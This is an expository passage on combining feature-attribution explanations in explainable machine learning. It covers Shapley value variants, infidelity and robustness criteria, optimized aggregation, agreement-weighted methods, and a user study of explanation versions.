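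*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) introduces REX, a method that rejects explanations it predicts to be of low quality instead of trying to improve them. In tests with LIME on five datasets, the percentage of low-quality explanations among those REX accepted was on average 10 percent lower than with the best competing method. Rejection could be useful when both $V$ and $B$ are large, since even the best combination of two equally bad explanations with uncorrelated errors only halves the error.

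*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025), a more closely related paper from statistics, combines machine-learning predictions with shrinkage to estimate many quantities at once. In its illustrative example, combining variance reduction, shrinkage and a prior adapted to each quantity gave the lowest mean squared error.

A similar method for Shapley values could use the amortized explanation twice. It would first serve as an additive surrogate for maximum sample reuse (MSR) and then be averaged with the corrected estimate. The corrected estimate is still unbiased, so $C$ is still zero.

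In the three-feature game, MSR with two sampled coalitions has an expected squared error of about 61. Using (9, 2, 2) as a surrogate reduces it to 34.5, and averaging the result with (9, 2, 2) at the best weight reduces it to 10.0. Averaging without the surrogate correction gives 11.4, so most of the benefit in this example comes from the weighted average.

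## Combining explanations that aim at different targets

A weighted average of $A$ and $M$ can be more accurate than either because both estimate the same vector $T$. People also average attributions from different methods, such as SHAP, LIME and gradient methods (which measure how the model's output responds to tiny changes in each feature). These methods define importance differently, so they can disagree even with unlimited computation.

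In the three-feature game, one rule gives each feature the change it makes when added to the empty set, $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$, or (4, 2, 0). Another gives it the drop when it alone is removed from the full set, or (11, 9, 3). *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) calls these pure and full effects. The Shapley values, (7, 5, 1), lie in between because they divide each interaction among its features. All three vectors are exact, so averaging the pure and full effects cancels no estimation error. The average is (7.5, 5.5, 1.5), which equals none of the three.

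Such disagreement is common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared top features, rankings and signs instead. In a separate study of 25 data scientists, 86 percent either resolved disagreements with ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve them.

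### Robustness and faithfulness

When explanations don't share a target, a combination of them can only be "better" by some other criterion. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) uses two criteria, and lower scores are better on both.

Average sensitivity measures robustness. It is the mean squared change in the explanation when small random noise $\eta$ is added to the input:

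$$\mathbb E_\eta\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x+\eta)\rVert^2.$$

Infidelity measures faithfulness to the model. The program removes a random set of features $U$ and compares the sum of their attributions with the actual drop in the output:

$$\mathbb E_U\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in U}\phi_i-\bigl[v(D)-v(D\setminus U)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Robustness alone is a weak criterion because an explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score. Infidelity, unlike robustness, depends on the model's output.

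Suppose $k$ methods give the explanations $\phi^1,\dots,\phi^k$ for one input, and let $e_j(U)$ be the expression inside the square for method $j$. If the weights $\omega_j$ sum to 1, the error of the combination $\sum_j\omega_j\phi^j$ is the weighted sum of the methods' errors. The best weights therefore solve

$$\min_\omega\ \sum_{j,l}\omega_j\,\omega_l\,\mathbb E_U[e_j(U)\,e_l(U)]\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \omega_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j\omega_j=1.$$

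For robustness, $e_j$ is the change in method $j$'s explanation, and a dot product replaces the ordinary product. To optimize both criteria, Decker and colleagues rescale the two objectives and add them. Standard software solves the problem separately for each input. These weights need no reference estimate or calibration data, unlike the weights on $A$ and $M$.

### A two-method example

Take the pure and full effects as the two methods, and let $U$ be any one or two of the three features, with all six sets equally likely:

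| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 2,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in v | 11 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Error of pure effects | −7 | −7 | −3 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Error of full effects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The infidelity is 42.3 for the pure effects and 11.2 for the full effects, and the average product of their errors is −15.2. The formula for two estimates of one target also works here, with these numbers in place of $V$, $B$ and $C$, and gives the pure effects a weight of 0.31. The combination is about (8.8, 6.8, 2.1), and its infidelity is 2.9.

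The exact Shapley values have an infidelity of 9.2 on the same test, so the combination is better by this criterion. It is still a poor estimate of the Shapley values. Its squared distance from them is 7.6, and its attributions sum to 17.7 instead of 13.

This happens because a faithfulness test has its own target, the additive function that best fits the output drops in the test. If the test removes only one feature at a time, the full effects fit perfectly. If it draws sets of features with KernelSHAP's probabilities and requires the attributions to satisfy efficiency, the Shapley values fit best. Minimizing infidelity therefore introduces a new target that depends on which features the test removes and what replaces them.

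### What "provably better" guarantees

For infidelity, Decker and colleagues proved that the combination's score equals the weighted average of the methods' scores minus a term for how much the methods differ:

$$Q(\omega)=\sum_j\omega_jQ_j-\sum_j\omega_j\,\mathbb E_U\bigl[(e_j-e_\omega)^2\bigr].$$

Here $Q_j$ is the infidelity of method $j$, and $e_\omega$ is the combination's error. In the example, the weighted average is 21.0 and the subtracted term is 18.1, which leaves 2.9.

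The subtracted term is never negative, so with any weights, the combined explanation's infidelity is at most the weighted average of the individual methods' infidelities. It can still be higher than the best method's. For example, a weight of 0.8 on the pure effects gives an infidelity of 22.7, which is below the weighted average of 36.1 but twice the infidelity of the full effects alone. Only the optimal weights are guaranteed to match or beat every method, because the options include putting all the weight on any one of them.

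The published formula is wrong for average sensitivity because it subtracts differences between the explanations instead of differences between how they change when the input changes. Suppose one method always returns (1, 0) and another always returns (0, 1). Their average never changes, so its sensitivity is 0, but the formula gives −0.5 with equal weights. With the correct term, the combination's sensitivity is still no higher than the weighted average of the methods' sensitivities.

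In practice, the program estimates the best weights from a limited number of random tests. A second theorem bounds the resulting loss in quality, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ with $m$ tests. The experiments used 50 tests to combine seven methods. The loss can never exceed the largest squared error allowed in a single test, but with 50 tests the bound at 95 percent confidence is at least 3.9 times that error. The bound is uninformative with fewer than 772 tests, so the support for using 50 comes from the experiments.

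### Experiments on image classifiers

Decker and colleagues combined seven methods on 500 ImageNet images, fitting the weights with 50 tests per image and measuring the scores with 200 new tests. To measure infidelity, they blurred a random 20 percent of each image. The sets of methods differed between the two criteria. In the table, the best single method for each model is the one with the lowest average score.

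| Model | Criterion | Best single method | Plain average | Optimized for this criterion | Optimized for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | sensitivity | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.456 |
| AlexNet | sensitivity | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.364 |
| ResNet18 | sensitivity | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.427 |
| MobileNetV2 | sensitivity | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.536 |
| MLP-Mixer | sensitivity | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.483 |
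| DenseNet121 | infidelity | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.514 |
| ResNet18 | infidelity | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.729 |
| MobileNetV2 | infidelity | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.467 |
| DeiT | infidelity | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.339 |
| Swin | infidelity | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.341 |

Optimized weights reduced sensitivity by 15 to 32 percent and infidelity by 7 to 13 percent compared with the best single method. Plain averaging did worse than the best single method in nine of the ten rows. A second baseline, which gives less credit to features the methods disagree on, performed much like the plain average.

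Weights optimized only for robustness had higher infidelity than the best single method on four of the five models, and weights optimized only for faithfulness had higher sensitivity on four of the five. Optimizing for both improved both scores on every model.

For many methods, the best weight varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, depending on the image. Part of the gain may therefore come from picking a suitable method for each image rather than from averaging. The experiments do not include a comparison with the best single method per image, chosen using the same 50 tests, which would separate the two effects.

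Fitting the weights took about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per image for faithfulness and 8 to 37 seconds for robustness, which requires recomputing explanations for noisy copies of the image. To make the methods comparable, Decker and colleagues took absolute values and divided each explanation by its largest entry. The result can show which pixels matter but not whether they raised or lowered the prediction.

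### Why agreement is weak evidence

Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over to their combination. Agreement between methods does not rule this out, even when they estimate the same target. The mean squared distance between two estimates is $V+B-2C$. A distance of 1 can come from two accurate estimates with unrelated errors ($V=B=0.5$ and $C=0$) or from two inaccurate estimates with nearly the same errors ($V=B=10$ and $C=9.5$).

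Methods with different targets can also agree because they depend on the same arbitrary choice, such as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (1, 0), the Shapley values are (0, 1). Removing one feature at a time gives the same answer, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients still matches the Shapley values, which are now (0.5, 0.5), but removing one feature at a time gives (1, 1).

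Some aggregation methods weight each explanation by its agreement with the others. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each explanation method's attributions to ranks, measures how well every pair of methods agrees, and gives each method a confidence score based on its agreement with the others. It then averages the ranks, weighted by confidence. One of its agreement measures, case alignment, checks whether the inputs with the most similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another.

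Weighting methods by their agreement with each other favours whichever kind of method is most common in the set. Suppose two nearly identical methods have an agreement of 1 with each other and 0.2 with a third. If confidence is the average agreement with the other two, the scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, so the third method gets only 14 percent of the weight, even if it is the only one without a serious flaw.

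Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE on neural networks for eight datasets. They used the combined explanations to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour predictor, which bases each prediction on the five most similar examples. For explanations of individual predictions, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of the ranks on seven of the eight datasets. It brought no significant improvement for explanations of whole models. Case alignment did about as well as simpler agreement measures. The test favours features that predict the outcome, whether or not the neural network uses them.

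Newer work combines methods in similar ways. *MESD* (2026) averages normalized SHAP and LIME explanations to make them more stable, and *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* weights rankings by several quality measures. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) objects that such methods assume consensus is always desirable and achievable.

Herbinger and colleagues instead divide the inputs into regions where the methods nearly agree. In one of their examples, a model contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Over all inputs, the pure effect of feature 1 is zero because the two cases cancel, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among inputs with $x_2=1$, the term depends only on $x_1$, so both effects are $3x_1$ and there is no need to average the methods.

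### Different Shapley values are different targets

The same problem occurs within Shapley values, because each rule for absent features defines its own game. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional rules are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. In the moving-company example, averaging the marginal values for sex and lifting, (0.10, 0), with the conditional ones, (0.05, 0.05), gives (0.075, 0.025). This average has the correct sum, so it would pass an efficiency check, but it measures neither what the model uses nor what each fact reveals about the prediction.

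By linearity, this average is the exact Shapley value of a third game, whose value function is the average of the other two. Sometimes the user wants that third game. For example, averaging baseline Shapley values over background rows gives the marginal Shapley values. Mixing the marginal and conditional rules also requires a reason to want the resulting game, and a lower sensitivity score is not such a reason.

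More sampling cannot remove the difference between a conditional and a marginal explanation either. Herbinger and colleagues proved that this difference is itself the explanation of the difference between the two value functions. A selective explanation therefore needs the same rule for $A$, $M$ and $R$. If $A$ and $R$ use a zero baseline but $M$ uses the marginal rule, the difference between the rules counts as error in $M$ under Theorem 1, and the weight moves toward $A$ even if $M$ is exact.

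### Comparing Shapley versions with people

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight Shapley versions. They trained the same kind of amortized explainer for each one, using FastSHAP's approach, to keep differences between algorithms out of the comparison. They explained logistic regressions and boosted trees on datasets about maternal health, credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud.

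Besides the baseline, marginal and conditional rules, they included four less common ones:

- The uniform rule draws absent features evenly from a fixed range.
- The joint-marginal rule draws each absent feature separately, which breaks all correlations between them.
- The counterfactual rule takes absent features from altered inputs that reach a chosen prediction.
- The filtered conditional rule uses only background rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

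Each of the 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with a randomly assigned version of the explanation or with none. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons. Participants decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The analysis adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience.

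The first numeric column below shows how often the explainer's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run for the same version. The other columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with giving no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| Version | Top feature matches | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
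| Zero baseline | 90% | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 83% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 86% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 80% | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 82% | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 63% | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | 90% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

If 50 percent of average explanations were rated clear, an odds ratio of 1.52 would mean 60 percent and 0.57 would mean 36 percent. The joint-marginal version was rated significantly clearer than average, although it can create combinations of feature values that never occur. Conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline explanations raised confidence the most but did not reliably improve accuracy. No version shortened the median review time.

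Explanations may have affected accuracy despite the lack of a reliable gain. The 95 percent interval for the joint-marginal version, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is possible.

Standard quality measures also had no positive association with people's ratings of clarity or confidence, and explanations concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend such measures for debugging, not as substitutes for tests with users.

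Explanations closer to their target were not rated clearer either. The two versions whose explainers most often found the correct top feature had the lowest clarity ratings, and across all eight versions the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.85. The versions also differ in what they measure, so this correlation does not show that errors make explanations clearer. However, an accurate estimate of an unhelpful target can still confuse people.

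The comparison is also weaker for the conditional and counterfactual versions because their explainers missed the top feature in 37 and 47 percent of cases, respectively. Participants' reactions to these versions may therefore partly reflect approximation error. The study could not measure the effect of that error on people because it did not keep the Shapley version fixed while varying only the accuracy of the estimate.
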